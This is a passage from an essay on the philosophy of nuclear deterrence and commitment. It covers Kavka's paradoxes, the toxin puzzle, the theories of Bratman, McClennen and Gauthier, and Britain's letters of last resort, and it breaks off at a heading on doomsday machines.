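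This removes any contradiction from Kavka's first paradox, but the good agent still has to become partly evil to do the right thing. Lewis accepted that consequence. He thought that an agent that corrupted itself would be good at first and evil afterwards, and that there was nothing more to say about which it really was.

### The best disposition changes after the attack

Lewis rejected the Inheritance Principle, but Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, raised an objection that works even for someone who accepts it. Suppose the defender adopts its disposition on Monday, the attack comes on Tuesday, and the defender must decide on Wednesday whether to launch its missiles. On Monday, the best disposition is to retaliate if attacked. By Tuesday night, the best disposition is not to retaliate. If an act is rational when it expresses the best disposition, the defender should change its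 disposition on Tuesday and not launch on Wednesday. Retaliation is therefore irrational by Gauthier's own standard. Since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, the defender could not rationally have intended it on Monday either. Vorobej thus keeps the link between intention and act but rejects the claim that forming the intention is rational.

MacIntosh, who was sympathetic to Gauthier's conclusion, tried several ways to save the argument. Gauthier had argued that on Monday the defender had already allowed for deterrence failing, so recalculating on Tuesday would count the failure twice. MacIntosh replied that the situation has changed by Tuesday, when the disposition can no longer prevent the attack and can only cause further harm. Gauthier could also say that it is best to be an agent that sticks to its old dispositions, since only such an agent can deter, but on Tuesday it is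 best to be an agent that reconsiders. It would have been useful on Monday if sticking to the plan were going to be rational on Wednesday, but that does not make it rational.

The defence MacIntosh examined at greatest length treats the disposition as a mechanism that the agent cannot switch off, like a doomsday machine inside its head. An agent that cannot rationally intend to retaliate can still rationally install the mechanism, because installing it is a different act with much better expected results. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a precommitment guaranteed retaliation. But Gauthier wanted retaliation to be a free and rational choice made after the attack. MacIntosh compared the mechanism to a slow poison with no antidote. If someone poisons your soup and regrets it after you have drunk it, he has killed you freely, but he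 did not choose to kill you after you drank. Likewise, an agent that installs the mechanism on Monday is responsible for the missiles launched on Wednesday, although it did not choose then to launch them. If someone offered it a way to switch the mechanism off on Tuesday, Gauthier's principle would require it to accept.

The argument therefore gives a defender a good reason to bind itself, but no reason to retaliate if it is still free to choose. Gauthier later gave up his conclusion. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that carrying out an apocalyptic threat would not be rational, even for an agent that had reasonably expected to benefit from making it.

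### Changing what the defender wants

MacIntosh nevertheless believed that retaliation could be rational. He thought that Gauthier and his critics wrongly assumed that the defender's preferences stay fixed. A defender that wants as little harm as possible can best achieve this by changing its preferences, so that it still wants minimal harm if no one attacks but wants retaliation above everything if someone does. It can then intend to retaliate, because it would want to. After an attack it retaliates because that is what it most prefers, and it has no reason to change its preferences back, since it no longer wants to minimize harm in all circumstances. At every point it does what best serves its preferences at the time.

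Lewis's point about desires that conflict with an agent's other desires does not apply here, because MacIntosh's defender replaces all its preferences. MacIntosh argued that rational agents try to bring about what they want, whether or not they will still want it when it comes, so they can satisfy a preference by giving it up. He imagined someone who will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to want very badly not to have it. If you change your preference, you will get the thing, although you will not enjoy having it. Similarly, people who leave money to their families in a will do not expect to be there to enjoy the result.

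The proposal's drawback is that it replaces the defender with one that would want to retaliate. In Schelling's terms, such an agent is giving a warning, which doesn't raise the credibility problem that a threat does. The proposal also assumes that an agent can change its strongest preferences for strategic reasons, which is much of what Kavka's good agent found difficult. Morally, the change looks very much like self-corruption. MacIntosh denied that the new preference would be monstrous in these circumstances, but he did not argue the point in that paper.

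### Whether a rational agent could mean it

In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) defended a position that requires no new preferences. He agreed with Kavka that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate and irrational to carry it out, but he denied that only an irrational or corrupted agent could have that intention.

One argument for Kavka's view is that a rational agent is by definition disposed to act rationally, whereas the intention to retaliate is a disposition to act irrationally. Kroon replied that a disposition need not show itself in every circumstance. A glass is fragile even if some unusual treatment would stop it from breaking, and people are not irrational now just because Alzheimer's disease would make them irrational. It also does not seem irrational to arrange to become irrational later. In Kroon's example, Smith knows that a certain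 event would make her psychotic, with disastrous results for whoever caused it. Because this deters people from causing the event, her decision to decline a treatment that would remove the danger seems sensible.

But Smith expects to behave that way without intending to, and Kroon accepted that this makes her a poor model of a deterrer. The argument he took most seriously is about how people form such intentions. To decide what to do if an attack comes, an agent imagines the attack and reasons from what it now believes and values. A rational agent that does this will see that retaliation is pointless and decide against it, so it cannot come to intend retaliation.

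Kroon answered that this leaves out anger. When an agent imagines the destruction of its country, despite all it has done to prevent this, it may find that it cares more about revenge than about anyone's interests. It can then decide, within the imagined situation, to retaliate, while knowing that this would be irrational. Because the anger comes from what the agent already values, it can recognise the decision as its own, whereas Smith cannot recognise a decision that comes from her psychosis as hers. The agent then acquires the weapons and makes sure that no long review would delay their use. All this is rational, because rivals can see that even a rational agent might lose self-control after such an attack.

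Kroon held that if deterrence fails and the agent retaliates, it is irrational from then on. An agent with the same intention whose rival never attacks remains fully rational, so the difference between them is luck. He also admitted that people are often wrong about how they would behave, as when they feel brave while watching a film. He thought the agent's imagined anger would be a better guide to its behavior when the attack was on its own country than when it was on an ally, and that this was why American promises to retaliate on behalf of Western Europe were hard to believe.

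Kroon said that a truly rational agent would not retaliate when the time came. The threat therefore works only because the rival cannot be certain that the agent will stay rational. That uncertainty may be enough to deter the rival if the retaliation would be severe. But the rival is then deterred by the risk that the agent will act irrationally, and it is debatable whether an agent that relies on such a risk intends to retaliate. Kroon argued that if the agent's state of mind does not count as a rational intention, then a serious deterrent threat does not need one.

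### Whether the threat is permissible

Dworkin rejected the claim that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate, at least when the threat is to kill civilians with nuclear weapons. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had argued that it is wrong to intend to use the weapons because using them would be wrong. Dworkin reasoned in the other direction, from the threat to the act. He agreed with Kavka and Lewis that retaliating would be irrational even when the threat had been rational, but he thought that if we are morally entitled to make a threat, we need no further moral justification for carrying it out.

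Dworkin's example was a fine for drunk drivers that pays the medical bills of people hurt in road accidents. Without a law announced in advance, the state could not simply take money from a drunk driver who had injured nobody. With the law in place, the state may collect the fine because the driver knew about it, could have avoided it and had no right to drive drunk. A nuclear threat, however, puts children and hospital patients at risk, and they cannot prevent the attack that would trigger retaliation. Dworkin considered the argument that they benefit because nuclear weapons make conventional war less likely. He knew of no evidence that they gain more than they lose, and he thought such an argument reasonable only among members of one's own moral community.

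Dworkin used two imaginary defence systems to show that the wrong lies in more than the risk to civilians. Each deflects half of the incoming missiles. The first sends them to the attacker's cities, and the second sends them back to their launch sites, which happen to be near cities. The two could put equal numbers of civilians at risk. But if the attacker dispersed its urban population, a defender with the first system would have to find new ways to threaten those people, whereas a defender with the second would lose nothing if the attacker moved its missiles away from the cities. Dworkin thought only the second system permissible, because the first depends on civilians being in danger.

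Dworkin also permitted bluffing, since a leader who has secretly decided never to fire is not willing to kill anyone. But in Kavka's situation the rival would probably see through a bluff, so a defender that lacked something like the second system would have to give up the threat, even if this made an attack much more likely. Kavka's premise about great harms rules out giving it up, so Dworkin has to reject the premise as it applies to threats against civilians.

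### Whether real deterrence was like this

Lewis thought the paradox was sound but had nothing to do with American policy. He compared it to a bargain in which the Devil saves seven other souls in return for yours. The bargain would make you both a hero and a damned soul, but a Christian should reply that the Devil has no power to save anyone, so the case cannot arise. Lewis thought it equally preposterous that a commander could know after a nuclear attack that nothing was left but revenge. The commander would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some were, but not how much of the country would survive, how many weapons the enemy had kept back, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. A counterattack might be the best gamble available. Officers could therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. Carrying out that intention would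 not be wrong, so Kavka's fourth condition fails.

The first condition also fails if this more limited intention is enough to deter, and Lewis was confident that it was. Even an attack aimed only at unfired missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy could not be sure that angry survivors would stop there. Like McGeorge Bundy, who argued that the mere existence of large arsenals deters, Lewis thought this uncertainty was the main deterrent. Lewis added that a far smaller American arsenal had deterred Stalin.

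Kavka and Kenny objected that any limited plan was backed by a threat to answer an all-out attack with an all-out attack, a response that could only be revenge. Lewis agreed that such a response could never be right. But he doubted that anyone could recognise an all-out attack while it was happening, and he hoped and believed that nobody intended to respond that way. The United States had plans for "massive attack options", but Lewis warned against inferring intentions from plans, since planners prepare many options that nobody means to use. Kroon disagreed. He thought real governments had sometimes held the policy Kavka described, if only inconsistently or as a last resort. The absence of a nuclear attack does not show who was right, since fear of the plans alone might have prevented one.

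## The toxin puzzle: intending what one will have no reason to do

A conversation about Kavka's deterrence paper led him to another puzzle, with no enemy and no victims. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink it the following afternoon. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will check your intention. If you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin. You don't have to drink it to get or keep the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have been paid.

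The money is harder to earn than it looks. If at midnight you expect to leave the vial alone, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will show that. You might decide that you will drink, since a day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking cannot change that. You will then have no reason to drink, and you already know this at midnight. Nor can you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, because anyone with that plan expects not to drink.

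Kavka ruled out the easy solutions. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink the toxin, or signing a pledge to give everything you own to the political party you like least. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. Promising yourself that you will drink wouldn't help either, because you are not one of the unusual people who never release themselves from such promises.

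The toxin puzzle leaves only the question of whether an agent can commit itself just by deciding to. In the nuclear case, a good agent might fail to form the intention for other reasons, such as the wrongness of retaliating. Drinking the toxin harms nobody else, and you would gladly accept the illness in exchange for the money, so neither wrongness nor fear is the obstacle. The intention to drink is also unconditional. A deterrent intention that works never has to be carried out, but everyone who wins the million must still decide the next afternoon whether to drink.

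### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under the control of the will. If an intention were a command to yourself, you could simply give the command at midnight. He thought an intention was instead a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, meaning features or consequences of it that the agent values. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. Kavka compared this to the way belief depends on evidence. A reward for believing that it is raining will not make you believe it while you are looking at a dry street.

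Philosophers call the million dollars a *state-given* reason. *Reasons to Intend* defines this as a reason that comes from the value of being in a state of mind, independently of the value of acting on it. Some hold that state-given reasons are not real reasons for intending. Semerani (2025) discusses this view in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle* as one of several competing explanations of why the intention seems impossible to form.

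The difficulty remains even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, priced the illness at $100,000 and imagined a lie detector that recognises 90 per cent of true statements and 80 per cent of lies. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect to gain $800,000, compared with $200,000 for someone who falsely claims to have the intention. The first figure deducts the full $100,000 for the illness, on the assumption that people who intend to drink will drink. Wapner concluded that the calculation identifies the best option without showing that a rational person can take it. He compared the intention to a golfer's follow-through, which happens after the ball has left the club and cannot affect its flight. A golfer who knew that he would be unable to follow through could not make the right swing.

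Yet people often seem to do what Kavka thought so difficult. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff 2022) gives an example in which someone offers you thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the ten weeks he will be away. You could sincerely agree, take the money and then mow the lawn. Nobody would normally call you irrational for doing so, even though the mowing was not worth the effort before you agreed. If the agreement can make it rational to mow, perhaps intending to drink the toxin can likewise make it rational to drink it.

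One difference is that you owe the mowing to someone, whereas the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink. Some philosophers have tried to supply the missing obligation by treating the intention as a promise to oneself. Levy rejects that argument in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* because intending to do something does not amount to promising it. The other way to defend drinking is to argue that a rational agent sometimes has reason to keep to a plan just because it was a good plan to adopt.

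### Bratman and the test of regret

The philosopher Michael Bratman has done much of the work on when agents should keep to their plans. Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the observation that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill in the details later, which lets them organise their lives and coordinate with others. Plans would be much less useful if people reconsidered them at every step, since their time and attention are limited. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman therefore holds that intentions should resist reconsideration, often because of good habits and without deliberation.

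That doesn't yet justify drinking the toxin. You have all morning to reconsider, and an obvious reason to do so. Bratman needed an account of when an agent that does reconsider should still keep to its plan. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise it, his account includes a condition about regret, with two parts:

- If you kept to the plan, you would be glad of it at the plan's end.
- If you abandoned the plan, you would regret it at the plan's end.

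Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, discusses someone who has a policy of drinking only one glass but would now prefer a second. He questions whether the person's present preference should always decide what it is rational to do. If the person would later be glad to have stopped at one glass and would regret a second, keeping to the policy can be rational despite the present preference.

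The toxin plan fails both parts of Bratman's test. If you drink, you will later wish you had avoided the day's illness, since you would have had the million anyway. You will have nothing to regret if you don't drink. So you should abandon the plan in the afternoon, and because you can foresee this, you cannot rationally form the intention at midnight. Bratman's test thus supports Kavka's conclusion while still allowing a rational agent to resist temptation.

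A critic can ask why the agent's view at the end of the plan should matter so much. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, explains that Bratman first appealed to the practical need for stable intentions, and later to a broader theory of what gives an attitude authority to represent the agent. But on the evening of the offer, you would also want to be someone who will drink the toxin tomorrow, so anyone who thinks that this earlier view should count will find the test biased towards the later one.

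### McClennen and resolute choice

Edward McClennen gave more weight to the earlier view in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He compared two ways of making choices over time. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want to do later and rejects any plan it would not complete. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and then fits its later choices to that plan.

The sophisticated chooser predicts that it will not drink, so it cannot form the intention and gets nothing. The resolute chooser intends to drink, collects the million and drinks. Both would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so the resolute chooser ends up much better off by either's standards. McClennen took this kind of advantage as a reason to think resolute choice is rational. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he regarded weakness of will as a "sign of imperfect rationality". On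 this view, a person who gives up a good plan without having learned anything new is the one who needs to explain their choice.

An agent that never made a plan could reason the same way. It could ask what it would have resolved to do if it had thought about the matter beforehand, and then do that.

The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that strong resolution leaves the agent too little to decide at the time of action, like a machine locked into its plan. A defender of resolute choice can reply that the agent is free to stop and sees good reason to continue. A more serious worry is that the rule "carry out whatever plan was best to adopt" also covers threats. If threatening retaliation was the best plan before an attack, the rule requires retaliating after it. Gauthier accepted this in 1984, but later sought a theory that would justify drinking the toxin without requiring retaliation.

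### Gauthier's comparison with having no plan

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier proposed that a rational agent should carry out its plan if it expects doing so to leave it better off than never having adopted the plan, even if abandoning the plan now would be better still. If it expects carrying out the plan to leave it worse off, it should do whatever is best from then on. It can sincerely adopt a plan only if it expects the plan to pass this test when the time comes.

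In his example of a kept promise, two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. The farmer whose crops ripen first sincerely assures the other that if he gets help now, he will help in return. He is about to retire to Florida, has no particular affection for his neighbour and no longer needs a good reputation, so once he has been helped, helping in return would only be a burden to him. The neighbour can tell whether the assurance is sincere and will help only if it is.

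The table applies the test to the toxin, this assurance and the threat in the two-move game. The toxin figures are invented, with the million valued at 100 and the illness at −10. The harvest figures come from one of Gauthier's examples.

| Plan | Never adopted | Adopted and carried out | Adopted, then abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink the toxin | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Return the neighbour's help | 5 | 8 | 10 |
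| Retaliate after a failed threat | −100 | −500 | −100 |

In every row, the agent would do better by abandoning the plan at the last moment. But someone who drinks the toxin is 90 better off than if he had never intended to drink it, and the farmer who returns the help is 3 better off than if he had harvested alone. The defender who retaliates is 400 worse off than if it had never made the threat. So Gauthier's theory permits drinking the toxin and returning the help, but rules out retaliating.

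In his earlier theory, Gauthier had ignored the fact that promises fall due when they have worked and threats when they have failed. An agent whose threat had failed had to check only that making it had been reasonable given what the agent knew beforehand. He now argued that the failure shows the agent that threatening was not its best course, however reasonable it had been to believe otherwise. The farmer learns no such thing when his neighbour helps him, because his assurance has worked. This is why Gauthier withdrew his defence of nuclear retaliation.

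### The price of the test, and threats as a policy

The test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose mutual help has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 0.2 chance of being worth 0, and he finds out which only after his neighbour has helped. His expected gain from exchanging help is 6.4, compared with 5 from harvesting alone. But if mutual help turns out to be worth 0, he should not return the help, because 0 is worse than 5. He can therefore sincerely promise to return it only if mutual help turns out to be worth 8. His neighbour values receiving help in return at 10, giving help for nothing at 0 and working alone at 9. The conditional promise is worth only 8 to the neighbour, so he refuses it, and both farmers lose an exchange that each expected to benefit from.

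Gauthier's solution was to let agents adopt general policies and to test each policy as a whole. A company that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money once and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. This could make retaliation rational even in the last town of Selten's chain store game. If a policy of fighting has deterred 19 rivals and the twentieth enters anyway, the store ends up with 95 if it fights and 97 if it yields. It would have earned 40 without the policy, so fighting passes Gauthier's test even though the store has no later rival to deter.

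A policy cannot justify what Gauthier called an *apocalyptic threat*, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed and the threatener carried it out. The loss would exceed everything the policy had gained or could be expected to gain. An agent that knows this cannot sincerely make the threat, even if the chance of failure is tiny and making it offers the best prospects. Gauthier accepted that a rational agent might therefore be unable to save itself from a serious misfortune. He thought no theory of reasons could guarantee that an agent who successfully acted on its reasons would have the best life as judged from every point in time. He also suspected that even ordinary threats might have no place among fully rational people, because the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

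Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticised Gauthier's and McClennen's answers to the puzzle and critically examined Kavka's conclusions. MacIntosh developed an objection that applies to both of Gauthier's theories and used it to argue for a different solution.

### MacIntosh's objection

MacIntosh calls this objection the *reversion problem* in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. It resembles Vorobej's point that the best disposition changes after an attack, but it applies to promises as well as threats. The best intention for you to have at midnight is to drink the toxin, but a minute later, when the scan is over, it is not to drink. Your desires have not changed, so whatever made it rational to adopt the first intention now makes it rational to replace it. The farmer has the same reason to drop his intention once his neighbour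 has helped him. MacIntosh concluded that neither of Gauthier's theories makes it rational to keep assurances or carry out threats. In practice, both imply the same actions as the ordinary view that one should do whatever is best at the time.

Gauthier can answer that the first intention limits which options the agent may consider later. He suggested to MacIntosh in correspondence that an agent whose commitments would lapse like this does not deliberate in the most advantageous way. MacIntosh agreed, but he thought Gauthier had not described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. If the agent still wants what it wanted before, it has a reason to lift the limit as soon as the limit has served its purpose.

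MacIntosh also doubted that Gauthier's second theory was right to allow assurances and forbid threats. Suppose an attack is certain without a threat, and a sincere threat would fail one time in a hundred. Using the payoffs of the two-move game, the defender loses 100 if it makes no threat and an average of 5 if it makes a sincere one. Under Gauthier's test, the defender must accept the larger expected loss. MacIntosh pointed out that people who keep assurances also give up an advantage when the time comes. The farmer who returns the help gives up 2, and the defender who retaliates gives up 400, which he saw as a difference of degree. The farmer is still better off than if he had promised nothing, but MacIntosh did not think it obvious that a rational agent needs that consolation.

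MacIntosh then argued that Gauthier's theory contradicts itself. A defender could arrange for someone to brainwash it into wanting revenge, which would give it the intention to retaliate. The theory recommends this arrangement because it would probably prevent an attack, but MacIntosh thought that the theory must also forbid the arrangement because the resulting intention would be irrational by the theory's own standard. Gauthier's supporters could reply that the theory limits only the intentions an agent can reach by deliberating, not those it causes itself to have by other means. Kavka drew a similar distinction when he allowed a good agent to corrupt itself.

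### Wanting to keep the commitment

MacIntosh's alternative extends his earlier proposal about nuclear deterrence to promises. An agent that would benefit from making a commitment first changes its desires so that it will want to keep the commitment. The farmer would come to care more about returning help than about saving himself the work. In the toxin case, you would come to care more about carrying out your plan to drink the toxin than about avoiding the illness.

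This solves the reversion problem because a farmer who now cares most about returning the help would defeat his own aims by reverting to his old desires after the harvest. He would still drop the commitment if he found that it could never have influenced his neighbour.

People may not be able to change their desires in this way. MacIntosh suggested that a fully rational agent would need no brainwashing or drugs. Its desires would change automatically when it saw that the change would serve them, much as its beliefs change in response to evidence and as it comes to want the means to its ends. But wanting something as a means usually lasts only while it is useful. If you want to drink the toxin only to get the million, the desire should disappear once the money is in your account. The offer of money would have to make you want to drink, or value keeping the commitment, for its own sake. That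 seems about as difficult as forming the intention Kavka described. MacIntosh answers that this difficulty would show a failure of rationality in us, and that an agent whose desires did respond to such offers would never do anything irrational.

### Willing, wanting and being bound

Gauthier tried to make drinking the toxin seem less strange by comparing it to being bound. Suppose the billionaire would instead pay you the million dollars to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. The money would still be worth a miserable night and a day's illness, so agreeing would be rational. Gauthier argued that making up your mind to drink must then be rational too, since it gets you the money without the miserable night.

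The comparison shows that it would be better to make up your mind if you could, but not that you can. To make up your mind, you have to expect that you will drink when you are free not to and would rather not. You can let someone strap you down while thinking that drinking is pointless, because you will have no decision to make in the morning. As with MacIntosh's doomsday machine inside the head, only the decision to install the mechanism has to be rational. The hitman in Kavka's story instead leaves you free to refuse the toxin but gives you an excellent reason to drink it.

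An agent that has changed its desires is also free in the afternoon, and it drinks because it wants to. We can call its choice rational without claiming that it can be rational to act against one's present desires. Calling the resolute agent's choice rational does require that claim, because this agent still dislikes being ill and its only reason to drink is the plan it made the day before. An observer can predict the agent on the couch by inspecting the straps. To predict the agent with new desires, the observer has to know what it now wants and whether that will last until the afternoon. To predict the resolute agent, the observer has to know how it reasons about past plans, because its desires alone would suggest that it won't drink.

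These differences matter most for threats that would be disastrous to carry out. Both Bratman's test and Gauthier's later theory imply that a rational defender could not commit itself to such a threat just by deciding to. A defender that accepts this and still wants a real threat has to come to want retaliation, or arrange for it to happen without any further decision.

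## Sealed letters and automatic retaliation

A government that wants to be able to retaliate after it has been destroyed has to make arrangements beforehand. The British prime minister writes an order by hand and seals it. The Soviet Union built a system that looked for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detected them and the leadership had gone silent, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch.

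### The letters of last resort

Britain carries its nuclear weapons on four submarines and keeps at least one on patrol. The head of the armed forces briefs each new prime minister on the damage one of the missiles can do. The prime minister then writes four identical letters, one to each submarine's commander, with instructions for what to do if a nuclear attack has wiped out the British government. The historian Peter Hennessy, in *What are prime ministers for?*, called this perhaps the most daunting responsibility of the job. Andy Burnham took on this responsibility when he became prime minister on 20 July 2026, as Il Post reported in *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026).

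Forces News lists four orders that a letter can reportedly give the commander: to retaliate, to hold fire, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under American or Australian command if that is still possible.

The commander opens the letter only after a series of checks indicates that the prime minister and their chosen deputy are dead. Under the 1983 procedure, commanders had to first open a letter from the head of the fleet, which set out the conditions for reading the prime minister's. They could open that first letter if there had plainly been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval communications from the country had stopped for four hours. In accounts of the current procedure, commanders listen for several kinds of signal, including BBC Radio 4.

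When a prime minister leaves office, the Cabinet Office destroys the old letters unread. It cannot destroy the letter on a submarine already at sea, so a former prime minister's order can remain in force for a while. According to Naval Gazing (2026), Tony Blair was annoyed in 1997 that one submarine had left port with John Major's letter shortly before Blair took over.

An officer still has to act on the letter. The Spectator (2000) reported a radio interview in which Hennessy asked Sir Frank Cooper, once the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, what would happen if a prime minister went mad and ordered an unprovoked nuclear strike. Cooper answered that a prime minister can only authorise a strike, and that an officer, who has to give the order, would argue and then refuse. A commander who had just lost his country could also refuse, though he would be in a very different frame of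 mind.

### What prime ministers and ministers have said

James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, made the clearest statement. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that nuclear weapons were valuable only as a deterrent, but that he would have used them if he had felt it necessary. He added that if he had survived, "I could never, ever have forgiven myself". Callaghan was talking about ordering a strike himself, although HuffPost's *A History Of British Prime Minister's On Trident Nuclear Weapons* presents this as a disclosure of what he wrote in his letter. Despite being willing to order a strike, he might have written a different order for a commander to read after his death.

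Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, was one of the people who would have made the decision if Harold Wilson could not. He said the government had to make others think it would use the weapons, but then admitted, "In practice I would have not." The New Statesman also mentions online articles claiming that Major, Blair and Gordon Brown thought retaliation would be pointless once deterrence had failed, but treats this only as a claim.

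Healey's admission is probably better evidence than Callaghan's statement. A former prime minister who had secretly ordered restraint would have a reason to hide it, since revealing it might weaken the deterrent for his successors. Callaghan might therefore have said something similar whatever he had written. Healey made his admission despite having the same reason to keep quiet.

Some politicians make their views known before they can write a letter. Boland (2015) reported in *Jeremy Corbyn has said he'd never use Trident* that Corbyn, then leader of the Labour Party, would refuse to use nuclear weapons. If he had become prime minister, his letter would have been sealed, but a rival could have made a good guess at its contents.

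### Why peace is no evidence about the order

As with other successful threats, years without an attack are not evidence about whether Britain would retaliate. A rival cannot see the letter, so the chance of an attack is the same whether the letter orders retaliation or restraint. Someone who was 60 per cent sure that the letter ordered retaliation should therefore still be 60 per cent sure after ten peaceful years. The Cabinet Office then destroys the letter, which is the only evidence that could have settled the matter.

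This assumes that nothing about the order leaks. If spies could sometimes learn what it was, an order to hold fire would make an attack slightly more likely, so peace would be weak evidence that the letter ordered retaliation, and weaker still if leaks were rarer.

Secrecy also means that a prime minister who wants as little harm as possible should order restraint, even before any attack. In the earlier calculation, a commitment to retaliate was worth making only because it made an attack less likely. An order that no rival can read doesn't change the chance of attack, so ordering retaliation only adds to the expected harm. Kavka's defender needed a real intention to retaliate because its rival would probably see through a bluff, but a bluff in a sealed letter is very hard to detect.

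But a rival can follow this argument too. If the rival were certain that every prime minister reasoned this way, it would expect every letter to order restraint, and the submarines would not deter it. To be deterred, it has to think that some prime ministers might order retaliation anyway, out of anger or a sense of duty, or might leave the decision to a commander who would retaliate. Even a small chance of retaliation may deter a rival that would lose several cities.

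### Deterrence by the existence of weapons

*Existential deterrence* is the view that nuclear weapons deter just by existing, because a rival cannot be sure how they would be used. Lewis and McGeorge Bundy both held this view, and *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT* (Lewis 1986) develops it by comparing it with two older answers to the problem of credibility.

One answer is to threaten something so terrible that even a small chance of it deters. Lewis attributes this answer to the "MADman", named after mutual assured destruction, the ability of each side to destroy the other whoever strikes first. The threat requires only a modest number of weapons, but if deterrence fails, the MADman can use them only to massacre civilians to no purpose.

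The "NUT" (after "nuclear use theorists") would rather make a threat that he would have good reason to carry out. He plans to attack the enemy's remaining weapons, which would limit the damage to his own side. This is a warning in Schelling's sense, but it is convincing only if the NUT has enough weapons to make the attack worthwhile. Those weapons would be most effective if used first, so both sides would be tempted to strike early in a crisis, and each would have to keep up with the other's arsenal.

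Lewis thought that neither plan was needed to deter a cautious enemy. He compared such an enemy to a burglar outside the house of a man who keeps a tiger. A sensible burglar stays away rather than trying to work out what the tiger would do at each stage. Even if someone has told him that the tiger is tame, and he has bought something that is supposed to stop tigers, he knows that he can't be sure what will happen. In the same way, an enemy that is pessimistic, sceptical and averse to risk will give great weight to the worst that the weapons could do, whatever anyone intends to do with them.

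If Lewis was right, a government can buy the MADman's small arsenal without adopting his plan to destroy cities. Lewis thought that if deterrence failed, the government should use its remaining weapons against the enemy's remaining weapons, and accept less effective attacks to spare civilians. This advice is hard to apply to a British submarine whose country may no longer exist. The reported option of joining an ally's forces comes closest to following it, since the ally might still have people to protect.

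The theory's weak point is its view of the enemy. The French philosopher Dupuy gave an example that counts against it in a review of Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* for Inference. By Ellsberg's account, Kennedy and Khrushchev each delayed an agreement for some hours during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to win concessions, when one estimate put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at ten per cent. Lewis's burglar would have given up when faced with that risk. Both leaders eventually settled, so the crisis shows that they were willing to run a large risk, not that they were unafraid of it.

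### Dupuy's argument that success undermines the threat

Most deterrents fail often enough for people to see the threat carried out. When a court fines some drunk drivers, for example, others learn that the law is serious. Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that nuclear deterrence has to work every time, because a single failure may be catastrophic. But as long as it works, nobody sees how a nuclear state responds to a nuclear attack, which is the evidence that would make the threat believable. Dupuy adds this to the familiar objection that a minimally rational government would not carry out a suicidal threat.

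*MAD Made World*, also by Dupuy and published in *Inference*, argues that a threat to retaliate fails whether or not it is a bluff. Once the enemy has attacked, the government cannot carry out the threat if it was a bluff, and the attack shows that the threat did not deter if it was sincere. The second part proves less than it seems to, because a threat that cuts the chance of attack from one in ten to one in a thousand has been very useful even if the attack eventually comes.

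The argument about demonstrations is stronger, but it concerns only one source of evidence. The bards of western India built up a record by carrying out their threats. A nuclear state can instead show that its missiles work, that its submarines are hard to find and that its crews train to fire. This does not prove that a crew would fire after a real attack, but no one has seen a nuclear state absorb such an attack and do nothing. A rival therefore cannot be sure how the state would respond, and that uncertainty may be enough to deter it.

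Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons, replied to Dupuy in Inference (2018) that nothing about deterrence is paradoxical. He argued that it works reasonably well, but that this isn't good enough. A single nuclear war would be unacceptable, and he thought a system run by emotional human beings will eventually fail. He cited Fidel Castro's letter urging Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if war seemed imminent as an example of such emotion. Dupuy answered that making everyone more rational would not help, because the standard theory requires leaders who are rational enough to avoid war and crazy enough to be believed when they threaten it.

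Dupuy's own solution is a version of existential deterrence without threats or intentions. It rests on an unusual view of time, in which nothing can happen except what does happen. He argues that on this view nuclear deterrence can be rational, but that it is a moral abomination, because a state able to kill a billion people has in a sense already killed them. One can accept what he says about demonstrations without accepting any of this, because Lewis's burglar only has to think, in the ordinary sense, that the tiger might attack.

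The long peace doesn't settle how well deterrence works, either. *The War That Must Not Occur* (Dupuy, 2023) recalls that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers disarmed drastically. Schelling later remarked that nobody seemed to find this extravagant at the time. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, later attributed the world's survival to luck. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the probability of eighty years of peace would have been under 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been about 45 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent about 92 per cent. So the peace is strong evidence against Snow's forecast, but it hardly helps us distinguish a risk of about one war a century from one ten times smaller.

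### Doomsday machines and Perimeter

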